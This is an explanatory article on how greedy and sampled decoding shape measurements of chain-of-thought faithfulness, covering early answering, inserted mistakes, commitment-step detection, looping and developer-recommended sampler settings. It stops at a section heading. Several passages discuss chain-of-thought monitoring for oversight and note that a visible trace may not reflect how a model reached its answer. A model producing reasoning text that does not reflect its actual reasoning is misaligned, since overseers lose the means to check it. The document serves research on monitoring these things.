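# Greedy and stochastic decoding in measurements of how language models reason

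## What is measured and where decoding enters

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A decoding rule uses those probabilities to pick a token and append it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Stochastic decoding, or sampling, draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them.

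To study how a language model reasons, researchers have it write out its reasoning before it answers. They then measure whether the answer depended on that reasoning and at which step the answer became fixed. A decoding rule produces the text they measure, and they usually need one again to get an answer from a shortened or altered version of that text, so the choice of rule can change the results.

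### From probabilities to text

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step, which does not guarantee the most probable text overall. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and a slightly less probable token now may be followed by a much more probable continuation.

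The usual adjustment before sampling is temperature. Underneath the probabilities lie raw scores, called logits, one for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. Dividing every score $u_v$ by the temperature $T$ and applying the softmax function gives the adjusted probabilities:

$$p_T(v)=\frac{\exp(u_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w/T)}$$

At $T=1$ these are the model's own probabilities. Lower values shift probability towards the top token, and higher values spread it out. The formula divides by zero at $T=0$, so "temperature 0" conventionally means greedy decoding, which is the limit as $T$ approaches 0.

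Take three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, they add up to 0.38, and the new probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Under greedy decoding they are 1, 0 and 0. The gap between 0.66 and 1 looks modest at one position, but it compounds. If ten positions in a row looked like this, sampling at temperature 0.5 would follow the greedy path through all ten only about 1.5% of the time. (Many positions in real text are far more lopsided, so actual traces part ways more slowly.)

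Top-p is the other common adjustment. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, after studying two failures of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Searching for high-probability text produced repetitive loops. Sampling from the unadjusted probabilities produced text that became incoherent, which they attributed to tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together are drawn too often. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities, and draws from the set. With $p=0.8$, the example above keeps its first two tokens, with rescaled probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Top-k sampling is a cruder method that keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

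Temperature and top-p values do not fully specify a sampling rule, because the result also depends on which is applied first. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, describe a sampler that applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) defines top-p as choosing the set from the model's unadjusted probabilities and then applying temperature within it. In the running example, with a temperature of 0.5 and $p$ of 0.85, applying temperature first brings the top two tokens to 0.89, which excludes the third. If top-p comes first, the top two reach only 0.8, so the third stays in the set and is sampled about 11% of the time.

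### Reasoning dependence and step location

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the working a model writes out before its answer. A trace is one instance of this working for one question, and a prefix is a trace cut off after a given step.

Reasoning dependence is how much the final answer changes when a researcher removes or alters all or part of the reasoning trace. The simplest measure counts changed answers. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) asks a model for only the number and compares it with the answer the model reached after reasoning. A score of 0.40 means the two differed for 40% of traces. A finer measure uses probabilities. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replace one step with an irrelevant fact and record how far the log-probability of the original answer falls.

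The score depends heavily on how one damages the trace. Swaroop and colleagues scored the same models in three ways. For their baseline, a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on final answers alone, the log-probability of the original answer on grade-school word problems fell by an average of 0.58 when they replaced a step and the model rewrote everything after it, 0.43 when they replaced the step but kept the later ones, and 3.47 when they deleted the step and everything after it. A fall of 0.43 makes the original answer about one and a half times less likely, and a fall of 3.47 makes it about 32 times less likely. Presumably the later steps, when kept, still contain the results that the damaged step was meant to supply. All three figures are called "dependence", but figures obtained by different methods are not comparable across papers.

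Step location is the position in a trace that a researcher assigns to an event, most often the answer becoming fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) places that event at the sentence after which the model's confidence in its answer rises most. By that rule, Google's gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Other rules give different locations. In *Concise-9B* (2026), the model would give its final answer when prompted partway through a trace, long before the text stated that answer as a conclusion.

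Neither step location nor reasoning dependence is the same as good reasoning. *Drop the Act* (2026) separates three properties that are often all called "faithful": whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, whether the written premises entail the answer, and whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation. A valid proof followed by a long restatement does badly on the first and well on the second. Step location is evidence about the first property, and reasoning dependence is evidence about the third, though only through changes in behaviour.

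People who oversee models want to read the reasoning and catch problems in it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The opportunity depends on the reasoning text being connected to the answer. If a model would give the same answer with its trace deleted, an innocent-looking trace is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer. If the answer became fixed at the third sentence of thirty, the self-checking in the other twenty-seven may not be real checking. Scalena and colleagues found that hedging and re-verification language was frequent after the answer had stabilised.

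Reasoning dependence also has a more direct use in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists, among the missing pieces, a way to evaluate which dangerous capabilities a model has without its chain of thought. Such an evaluation would measure reasoning dependence with the whole trace removed. Low dependence is not a problem in itself, because a capable model may not need the working on an easy question.

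### The tests of 2023

Much of this method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback to act as an assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks ranging from school science to algebra word problems. They sampled 100 traces per question at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards.

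For the answer they did something different. They appended a fixed question asking for the single most likely answer, supplied the opening of the reply up to a bracket, and read off the next-token probability of each option letter. Chance therefore entered the traces, and no random draw entered the reading of the option probabilities. (Taking the option with the highest of those probabilities amounts to greedy decoding restricted to the listed options.)

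They intervened on the traces in four ways. In the paper's example, the question is what 5! equals, and the full trace multiplies out the product and ends at 120.

Early answering cuts the trace after each sentence, starting from no sentences at all, and asks the model for its answer each time. In their illustration, Lanham and colleagues cut after "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" and the model answers 50. They summarised the results as an area over the curve, which is 0 if the cut traces always give the same answer as the full trace and rises as they disagree. It was 0.44 on AQuA, the algebra task, and 0.02 on the easier of two school-science sets, where the model scored 96% with or without reasoning. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest score, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one point, so the score did not simply track how much reasoning helped.

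For the mistakes test, a second model without the feedback training rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the first model then sampled the rest of the trace. The ranking of tasks was almost the same, but every score was higher, including 0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on the easy science set. The two curves are not strictly comparable, and some of the excess may be sampling noise, because a freshly sampled continuation can reach a different answer even when it contains no error.

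Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording of a trace carries hidden information. A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the original model continued from there, with hardly any change in accuracy. For this test, Lanham and colleagues included a chance baseline, plotting how often two independently sampled traces for the same question agree.

The filler test replaces the whole trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question, to see whether extra computation alone explains the benefit of reasoning. The dots did not improve accuracy. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) keeps the test's name but uses a single "..." and counts a trace as faithful if the answer changes. This version measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while the original measured accuracy.

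Lanham and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning across model sizes and found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. They took this to mean that larger models reason less faithfully on most tasks. They also acknowledged that they could not check any of the four tests against the model's real reasoning process because they had no independent view of it.

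*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) has since raised a specific objection to the mistakes test. Garcia corrupted the last third of worked solutions to grade-school problems, and the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell by 76 points. When only the closing line that states the answer was deleted first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. On solutions that end with such a line, the test had therefore mostly measured the effect of corrupting the stated answer. The effect shrinks towards zero at 32 billion parameters, and the solutions came from the benchmark rather than from the models themselves. Still, the result is a good reason to check what a trace contains before interpreting the effect of corrupting it.

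### The measurement as a sequence

Most later studies follow the same six stages, whatever they call them.

1. Generate a trace. The researcher puts the question into a prompt, often with an instruction such as "Think step by step", and a decoding rule writes the reasoning. Decoding enters here for the first time, along with the first piece of fixed wording.
2. Divide the trace into steps. Scalena and colleagues split at the punctuation that ends a sentence. *Concise-9B* places its cuts by length, at 2,048 tokens, 4,096 and so on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses headings, sentences and individual arithmetic steps. This needs no decoding, but the splitting rule limits where an event can appear to happen.
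3. Cut or alter the trace. Cutting requires no new text. Altering it may bring in a second model with its own fixed prompt, as in the mistakes test, and if the original model then rewrites the remainder, the decoding rule for writing traces comes into play again.
4. Obtain an answer. In forced answering, the researcher appends a fixed answer suffix such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and takes what comes next. The alternative is a rollout, in which the model carries on freely from the prefix until it answers. Decoding enters here for the second time, and in forced answering so does more fixed wording.
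5. Compare answers. Scalena and colleagues compare each prefix's answer with the one the full trace gives. *Drop the Act* compares it with the correct answer, so a trace that settles early on a wrong answer and stays there has no commitment point at all.
6. Average over traces and questions.

The last stage, filtering the traces, determines which cases the result covers. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model already answered correctly with no reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This is sensible if the aim is to find where in a trace useful reasoning has its effect, but it means that their average location, near the middle of the trace, leaves out many of the cases where the model had the answer from the start. Such cases can be common. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study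 of a model that forecasts events, the answer the model was forced to give before any reasoning matched its usual answer on 67% of questions.

Averages can also change for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Mehta reports that the dependence score of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.270 with one trace per problem to 0.891 with five. But the score is a share of individual traces, all drawn at the same temperature from the same prompt, so sampling more of them should reduce its variance without changing its expected value. With 100 problems, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so something else in the pipeline probably changed.

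At stage 4, a greedy answer omits much of what the model computed. Given a question and a prefix, the model has an answer distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible final answer. If removing a step lowers the probability of answer A from 0.9 to 0.6, with B taking the rest, greedy decoding returns A both times and the answer appears not to depend on the step. If the probability instead falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the greedy answer switches from A to B, although the shift is only a third as large. The forecasting study found changes of the first kind. Reasoning mainly sharpened the distribution, and for two-thirds of questions it concentrated probability on the candidate that already led. Comparing only the top answers cannot detect this change.

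Studies combine the two decoding choices in several ways. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), discussed below, compares the step at which an answer can be read from the model's internal activations with the step at which the text states it, and so doesn't require a forced answer.

| Study | How the trace arises | How the answer is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Sampled, temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95 | Probabilities of the option letters |
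| Mehta | Sampled, temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0, with no reasoning |
| Scalena and colleagues | Sampled, several per question | Greedy, after an answer suffix |
| Garcia | Worked solutions from the benchmark (main test) | Greedy |
| *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* | Greedy | Read from internal activations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Greedy | Probabilities of specified answer wordings |

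The last row refers to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* score the wordings "yes" and "no" at each position before the verdict appears. They avoid greedy rollouts because continuing greedily from a prefix of a greedy trace reproduces the rest of that trace, which makes the unchanged answer uninformative. They chose greedy traces so that others could reproduce them, and describe stochastic decoding as an important extension outside their main evaluation. Garcia also chose greedy decoding for reproducibility, and leaves sensitivity to temperature and prompt wording as open questions.

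## Generating the reasoning: one greedy trace or many sampled ones

Before cutting or altering traces, a researcher has to generate them, either by decoding one trace greedily for each question or by sampling several. The two procedures can produce different answers and traces of different lengths. With some models, greedy decoding produces text that never reaches an answer.

### Why a greedy trace may be unrepresentative

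Take a model that writes only two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the model answers yes with probability 0.55. After B, it answers no with probability 0.9. There are four possible texts:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, yes | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 |
| A, no | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 |
| B, yes | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| B, no | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Greedy decoding picks A and then yes. The most probable text is B followed by no, but greedy decoding cannot reach it because it discards B at the first position. Sampling at temperature 1 also gives no 63% of the time (0.27 from A followed by no, plus 0.36 from B followed by no).

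Lowering the temperature changes the majority answer. At temperature 0.5 the model still answers no 58% of the time, at about 0.33 the two answers are equally common, and below that yes is more common. A model's "usual answer" therefore also depends on the sampling temperature.

In this example, the choice of trace also affects which step appears to determine the answer. After the first token of the greedy trace, the two answers are still almost equally likely, at 0.55 and 0.45. In the 40% of sampled traces that begin with B, one answer is nearly certain after the first token. A researcher who looked only at the greedy trace would report that the first token has little effect on the answer, and would miss its large effect in the traces that begin with B.

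Longer texts add a second problem, which Aboulalaâ (2026) explains with a biased coin in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, yet a long series almost always contains some tails. Over 100 tosses, all heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with ten tails is much rarer, but there are so many of them that together they make up 13% of attempts. A greedy trace is like the all-heads sequence because it never includes a second-choice token, whereas a typical sampled trace includes many.

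Sampling at temperature 1, with no top-p or top-k, draws whole texts from the model's own probability distribution. Aboulalaâ calls it the correct choice for studying that distribution. Its drawback is incoherent text, which Holtzman and colleagues traced to improbable tokens. Most researchers therefore lower the temperature or use top-p, so they measure the model together with a particular sampler.

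### Greedy answers with no reasoning in them

In some older models, the greedy path contained no reasoning to measure. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave pretrained models questions in a bare question-and-answer format. These models had learned to continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions, and greedy decoding usually produced an immediate answer. Wang and Zhou then started a response with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily.

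With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large gave the wrong price, "$60.00", for 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. When the output began with "We", the tenth most probable first token, the model worked through the discount and reached the correct $64. Asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model answered odd with greedy decoding. With a different first token, it wrote that he was born in 1964, an even year.

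The model was also far more confident in an answer that followed some working. Wang and Zhou measured confidence as the gap in probability between the top two candidates at each answer token, averaged over the answer. In the glasses example it was 0.029 for the greedy answer and 0.994 for the answer after the working. When they chose the most confident of the ten paths for each question, accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, rose from 34.8% to 63.2% for PaLM-2 Large and from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral-7B. (The comparison gives ten attempts and a selection rule to one side and a single attempt to the other.)

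Ordinary sampling mostly failed to find these paths. Mistral-7B scored 7.5% when sampled at temperature 0.7, below its greedy score, and a majority vote over ten samples reached only 12.9%. Wang and Zhou attribute this to the model's strong tendency to answer directly, which meant the first token seldom varied enough to start a different kind of response.

If a researcher had measured reasoning dependence on PaLM-2's greedy outputs, the score on the glasses question would have been zero or undefined, because there was no reasoning to remove. On the tenth path, removing the working would probably have changed the answer from 64 to 60. How often the model writes any reasoning is a separate quantity from how much the answer depends on that reasoning when it is present. Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no for the first quantity on each question, and when the result is no, it provides no data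 for estimating the second. It would also be wrong to report the tenth path as the model's behaviour, because the model would rarely take it unaided.

Asking for reasoning removes much of the problem. PaLM-2 Large reached 75.1% under greedy decoding when prompted to work step by step. The effect was also weaker in instruction-tuned models. Mistral's tuned version gained 7 points from the same procedure, while the pretrained version gained 15. Current reasoning models write out their working before answering by default, so the result now matters mainly for studies of pretrained models and for prompts that do not ask for reasoning.

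### How accuracy changes with the decoding rule

A large gap in accuracy between greedy and sampled output is a warning that the traces differ in ways that matter, although accuracy doesn't measure reasoning dependence. In 2024 the gap was often large. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with unadjusted sampling at temperature 1, drawing 128 samples per question on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Greedy decoding scored higher on most tasks. Qwen2-7B scored 83.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and averaged 72.0% with sampling, while Llama-3-8B fell from 58.5% to 31.8% on HumanEval. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, lost less than a point on GSM8K. Sampling improved Llama-3-8B's score by about three points on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and most models did slightly better with sampling on the open-ended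 requests in AlpacaEval.

One of their examples is a real counterpart to the A/B model. A boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, his parents will not sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class attended, and the question is how many he can miss. Qwen2-7B gave the right answer, 4, under greedy decoding and a wrong one in 89% of 128 samples. Song and colleagues present this as a case where greedy decoding solves the problem, but the greedy trace reaches 4 by coincidence. In that trace, the model divides $60 by ten classes to get a price of $6, then subtracts that 6 from 10 to get a number of classes. A sound solution also subtracts 6 from 10, but there the 6 is the number of classes he has to attend. Someone who studied only the greedy trace would see a correct answer and apparent steps leading to it, with no sign that the model could not reliably solve the problem.

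The decoding rule can also change a trace's length. Llama-3-8B averaged 65 tokens on GSM8K under greedy decoding and 94 when sampled. Researchers who report a step's location as a share of the trace, as Scalena and colleagues do, are therefore dividing by a length that depends on the decoding rule.

Temperature 1 with no truncation is a harsh setting for small models, and the 2024 results do not show what happens at milder ones. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open-weight models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with the same questions, prompts and answer-reading code throughout. He used GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options. All thirteen also had a greedy run, and ten of them went through a fuller comparison that added samplers with truncation. The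 table gives MMLU-Pro accuracy in percent for six of those ten, sampled without truncation. (For Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma-3 and Qwen3-4B the figures are averages over versions stored at different numerical precisions.)

| Model | Greedy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 52.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 38.0 |
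| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.0 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 |

When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. Training after the base model made a difference, since Hermes-3 lost half as much as Llama-3.1-8B, which starts from the same base. On GSM8K, greedy accuracy was within about three points of accuracy at 0.7 for nine of the ten models in the fuller comparison. The exception was Hermes-3, which scored 82.0% with greedy decoding and 71.3% at 0.7. In a separate run with the same settings, it scored 77.3% at 0.7, so more than half of that gap may be noise. Each test had only 50 questions.

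The six fragile models lost accuracy because their text broke down. The share of outputs that ran to the token limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share with a wrong answer did not rise. This matters for reasoning studies because researchers may naturally discard unfinished traces. At temperature 1.3, only 19 of Llama-3.1-8B's 150 MMLU-Pro outputs ended with an answer in the requested form. Of those, 79% were correct, far above the model's overall accuracy at any temperature. Greedy decoding also scored 79% on the same questions. The finished outputs came from easier questions, so a dependence score computed only on them would describe easier questions.

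Below a temperature of 1.3, the choice of sampler mattered much less. Where accuracy held up, none of the truncation methods La Rosa tried improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Switching the order of top-p and temperature changed accuracy by at most 4 points on the seven models in his main comparison. So the choice of top-p probably does not explain the accuracy figures of an otherwise careful study at temperature 0.7. It could still affect the study's step locations, since two samplers can be equally accurate and produce different traces. La Rosa also kept the models' extended reasoning mode turned off. In a small check with it on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 56% at 0.7 to 46% at 1.3, although it had been stable with the mode off.

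### Loops in long greedy traces

Reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, often get stuck repeating themselves under greedy decoding. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often this happened on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature, and looping declined as the temperature rose.

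Smaller models looped more. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 reasoning model looped in 76% of responses at low temperature, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Students, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, also looped more than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

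They give a simple account of how this could happen. Suppose that at some point in a proof the training data takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. Suppose also that the student cannot tell which of five possible next steps is the correct one. The best it can do is spread the 70% over all five, at 14% each. Restating the fact keeps its full 30%, because it is easy to learn. In general, if the easy action has probability $p$ and the model cannot distinguish $n$ hard ones, each hard action gets

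$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

and greedy decoding picks the easy action whenever this is less than $p$. After the restatement the model faces much the same choice again, and picks the same action again. Sampling would move on to one of the five candidate steps 70% of the time, though often to a wrong one.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in small models trained from scratch to find paths through a graph. They also found a second mechanism that does not require a hard step. When several good continuations are about equally probable, small errors in the learned probabilities make one slightly more probable than the others, and the same errors tend to recur at similar points later in the trace. Greedy decoding then picks the same continuation each time. Once a passage has repeated, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again.

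Real traces show similar patterns. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept re-deriving the same fact in different words before collapsing into a single repeated sentence. When Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher model the text just before the final loop, also under greedy decoding, it made progress. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also reports, more generally, that repetition of meaning comes before repetition of text, and that an impasse in the reasoning triggers the repetition. A filter that looks for repeated strings will therefore detect a loop only some time after useful reasoning has stopped.

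Loops can badly distort the measured location of a step. If a trace has 40 sentences of reasoning followed by 400 repeated sentences up to the token limit, an answer that becomes fixed at sentence 30 is fixed 75% of the way through the reasoning but 7% of the way through the trace. Loops would also distort early-answering scores, since cuts inside the repeated part would almost all give the same answer, making the later steps look as though they did nothing.

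Discarding looped traces instead skews the sample toward easier problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of greedy responses on the hardest AIME problems and 13% on the easiest. A study that began with equal numbers of hard and easy traces and dropped every looped one would keep nearly two easy traces for every hard one.

The choice of decoding rule can have a large effect on a model's measured accuracy. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports results for the same trained models under greedy decoding and at temperature 0.6. Average accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points for models built on Qwen2.5-Math, but by 12 to 18 points for those built on a DeepSeek-R1 student model, because greedy decoding led to endless repetition. The spread between training runs also grew under greedy decoding, from at most 1 point to as much as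 9.6, though part of that increase must come from using one greedy response per problem instead of four sampled ones.

Raising the temperature mostly stops the loops, but Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. At high temperatures the student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, presumably because they still gave too little probability to the steps that make progress. A sampled trace from such a model may reach an answer but include many steps that make no progress, which a step-location study would count as reasoning.

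### What developers recommend

Developers of reasoning models generally tell users to sample. According to *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DeepSeek recommends temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and no system prompt for the smaller models it trained on R1's outputs. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek recommends sampling because it reduces repetition and so improves performance. By April 2025 this temperature and top-p were close to a convention. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists them for DeepSeek's smaller models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and for several similar models from other developers.

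For Qwen3 in thinking mode, Alibaba's Qwen team recommends temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. The team also warns "DO NOT use greedy decoding", saying it can lead to worse performance and endless repetition. With thinking switched off, it recommends temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8. Researchers now often treat a model's output at settings like these as its normal behaviour. Luo and Chen, whose sampler was described earlier, use "plain decoding" to mean running Qwen3-32B at the recommended thinking settings. Only 2.4% of those runs used up the thinking budget, which was 32,768 tokens on most of their tests.

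Recommended settings differ between developers, and sometimes within a single page. La Rosa found a default temperature of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 in a popular program for running models locally, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces, while Mistral suggests 0.15 for some models. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the page for a later Qwen model gives two sets of values for the same use, one with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 and the other with top-p 1.0 and top-k 40. Reporting only that a study used the recommended settings therefore doesn't identify its sampler.

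Following each developer's decoding advice makes models harder to compare. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* samples from the R1 student models and uses greedy decoding for the others. Each choice is reasonable alone, but any difference between the two groups' results includes the effect of decoding.

### The case for each

The argument for greedy decoding is mainly practical. Greedy decoding produces one trace per question that another laboratory can try to regenerate, although small numerical differences between machines can still make two greedy runs diverge. There is also no temperature, top-p or random seed to tune until the result looks good. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* reports that sampling improved both its own model and the baseline, but uses greedy decoding for its main results, for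 reproducibility and to avoid overstating its model's performance.

Generating one greedy trace per problem also takes much less compute than sampling many. *Light-R1* (2025) reports differences of more than 3 points between runs of the same model when each question had 16 sampled responses or fewer, and uses 64, as DeepSeek did. *QuestA* (2025) typically uses 32. At 64 responses per problem, a 30-problem contest requires 1,920 traces instead of 30. If the researcher then forces an answer at ten points in each trace, the model must generate 19,200 answers instead of 300.

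I'd be more convinced by the reproducibility argument if saving text were difficult.

Researchers can publish their sampled traces, as La Rosa did with every output in his study, so that others can cut and score the same text. Luo and Chen similarly used stored traces within their own study to test two methods of stopping a trace early. Greedy decoding does save the work of producing and processing many traces.

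But as discussed above, developers of reasoning models advise against greedy decoding, so users seldom have reason to choose it, and it can produce loops. One greedy trace also cannot show whether the model would nearly always reason this way or whether, as in the karate problem, it would reason differently in most attempts.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go much further and argue that deterministic inference "kills" a model's ability to express uncertainty, its emergent abilities, its reasoning and its safety alignment. They were responding to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that had published methods for making a model return identical output every time. Some of their claims hold up much better than others.

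The claim about reasoning is close to true by definition. Self-consistency, for example, takes a majority vote over several sampled traces, and ten copies of one greedy trace amount to a single vote. In Wang and Zhou's results, Mistral-7B with a prompt asking for reasoning scored 17.5% with greedy decoding and 39.4% with a vote over ten samples. This shows that other traces contain useful information, but not that the greedy trace misrepresents how the model reasons.

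On safety, Joshi and colleagues argue that rare dangerous outputs appear only when one samples many times and varies the prompt. Arithmetic supports the case for repeated sampling. An output with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, but greedy decoding will miss it unless it lies on the greedy path. Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a harmful output occurs. If a harmful answer is a single token with a probability of 0.55, greedy decoding gives it every time rather than 55% of the time.

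The claim that deterministic evaluation hides fragility is based on models that look reliable on standard prompts and fail on reworded, reordered or noisy ones. But a researcher can run greedy decoding on a hundred paraphrases of a prompt, so these failures are evidence against using only one prompt, not against using only one decoding rule.

The claim that abilities which emerge with scale "vanish" under greedy decoding is the most doubtful as a general rule. Song and colleagues found that small models had higher average accuracy with greedy decoding than with sampling. Qwen2-0.5B, for example, scored 31.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 14.3% with sampling. They also found that Llama-3-8B could beat GPT-4-Turbo on the same test if one picked the best of its many samples. Whether greedy decoding hides an ability therefore depends on whether having the ability means succeeding on a typical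 attempt or on at least one of many.

The title's attack on determinism also conflates reproducibility with the absence of sampling. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism, meaning identical output down to the last bit, as requiring no sampling. But a sampler's random draws come from a number generator with a recorded starting value, or seed. On a system that removes the numerical differences, the same seed gives the same trace, so a researcher can sample a hundred traces with a hundred seeds to study the spread of a model's reasoning and still reproduce each one.

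## Forcing an answer from a partial trace

To find the step at which an answer became fixed, a researcher needs to know what the model would answer partway through a trace. The usual method is forced answering, in which a suffix added to the partial trace prompts the model for its answer. The researcher then has to decide whether to record only the top answer or also the answer probabilities, and which rule to use to identify a single commitment step from a series of readings. These decisions can move the commitment step from the middle of the same trace to the very end.

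### The procedure

Scalena and colleagues sampled sixteen traces per question for gpt-oss-20b and eight for gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-14B, all at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. The questions came from AIME 2025, MATH-500 (500 competition-style mathematics problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and a set of logic puzzles.

They built $n+1$ inputs from a trace of $n$ sentences. Each input contains the question, a marker that opens the model's reasoning, the first $i$ sentences of the trace, a marker that closes the reasoning, and the suffix "Therefore, the final answer is" followed by an opened answer box. The value of $i$ runs from $0$, where the reasoning is empty, to $n$, where it is complete. The closing marker and the opened box make an answer the natural continuation, rather than more reasoning.

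The model then decodes greedily for at most 64 tokens. A checker compares the result with the answer from the full trace and treats equivalent forms, such as 3/2 and 1.5, as the same.

Alongside each greedy answer, Scalena and colleagues record a step confidence, $p_i$, and place the commitment step (their "commitment boundary") at the sentence where it rises most:

$$i^*=\arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

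The main text defines $p_i$ as the probability of the most probable token after the suffix, whichever answer that token begins, but an appendix defines it as the probability of the first token of the full trace's answer. Suppose the full trace's answer is 35, and one sentence switches the model from 90% confidence in 12 to 90% confidence in 35. Then $p_i$ stays at 0.9 under the main-text definition but jumps from 0.1 or less to 0.9 under the appendix definition. Anyone reproducing the reported positions needs to know which definition produced them.

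The largest-rise rule always returns a sentence, even when confidence climbs in small, nearly equal steps, so it is informative only if one rise is much larger than the others. In 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, confidence usually rose mainly in one jump. The largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest at the median, and confidence at most steps was near its level either without reasoning or with the full trace.

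### Traces that drop out

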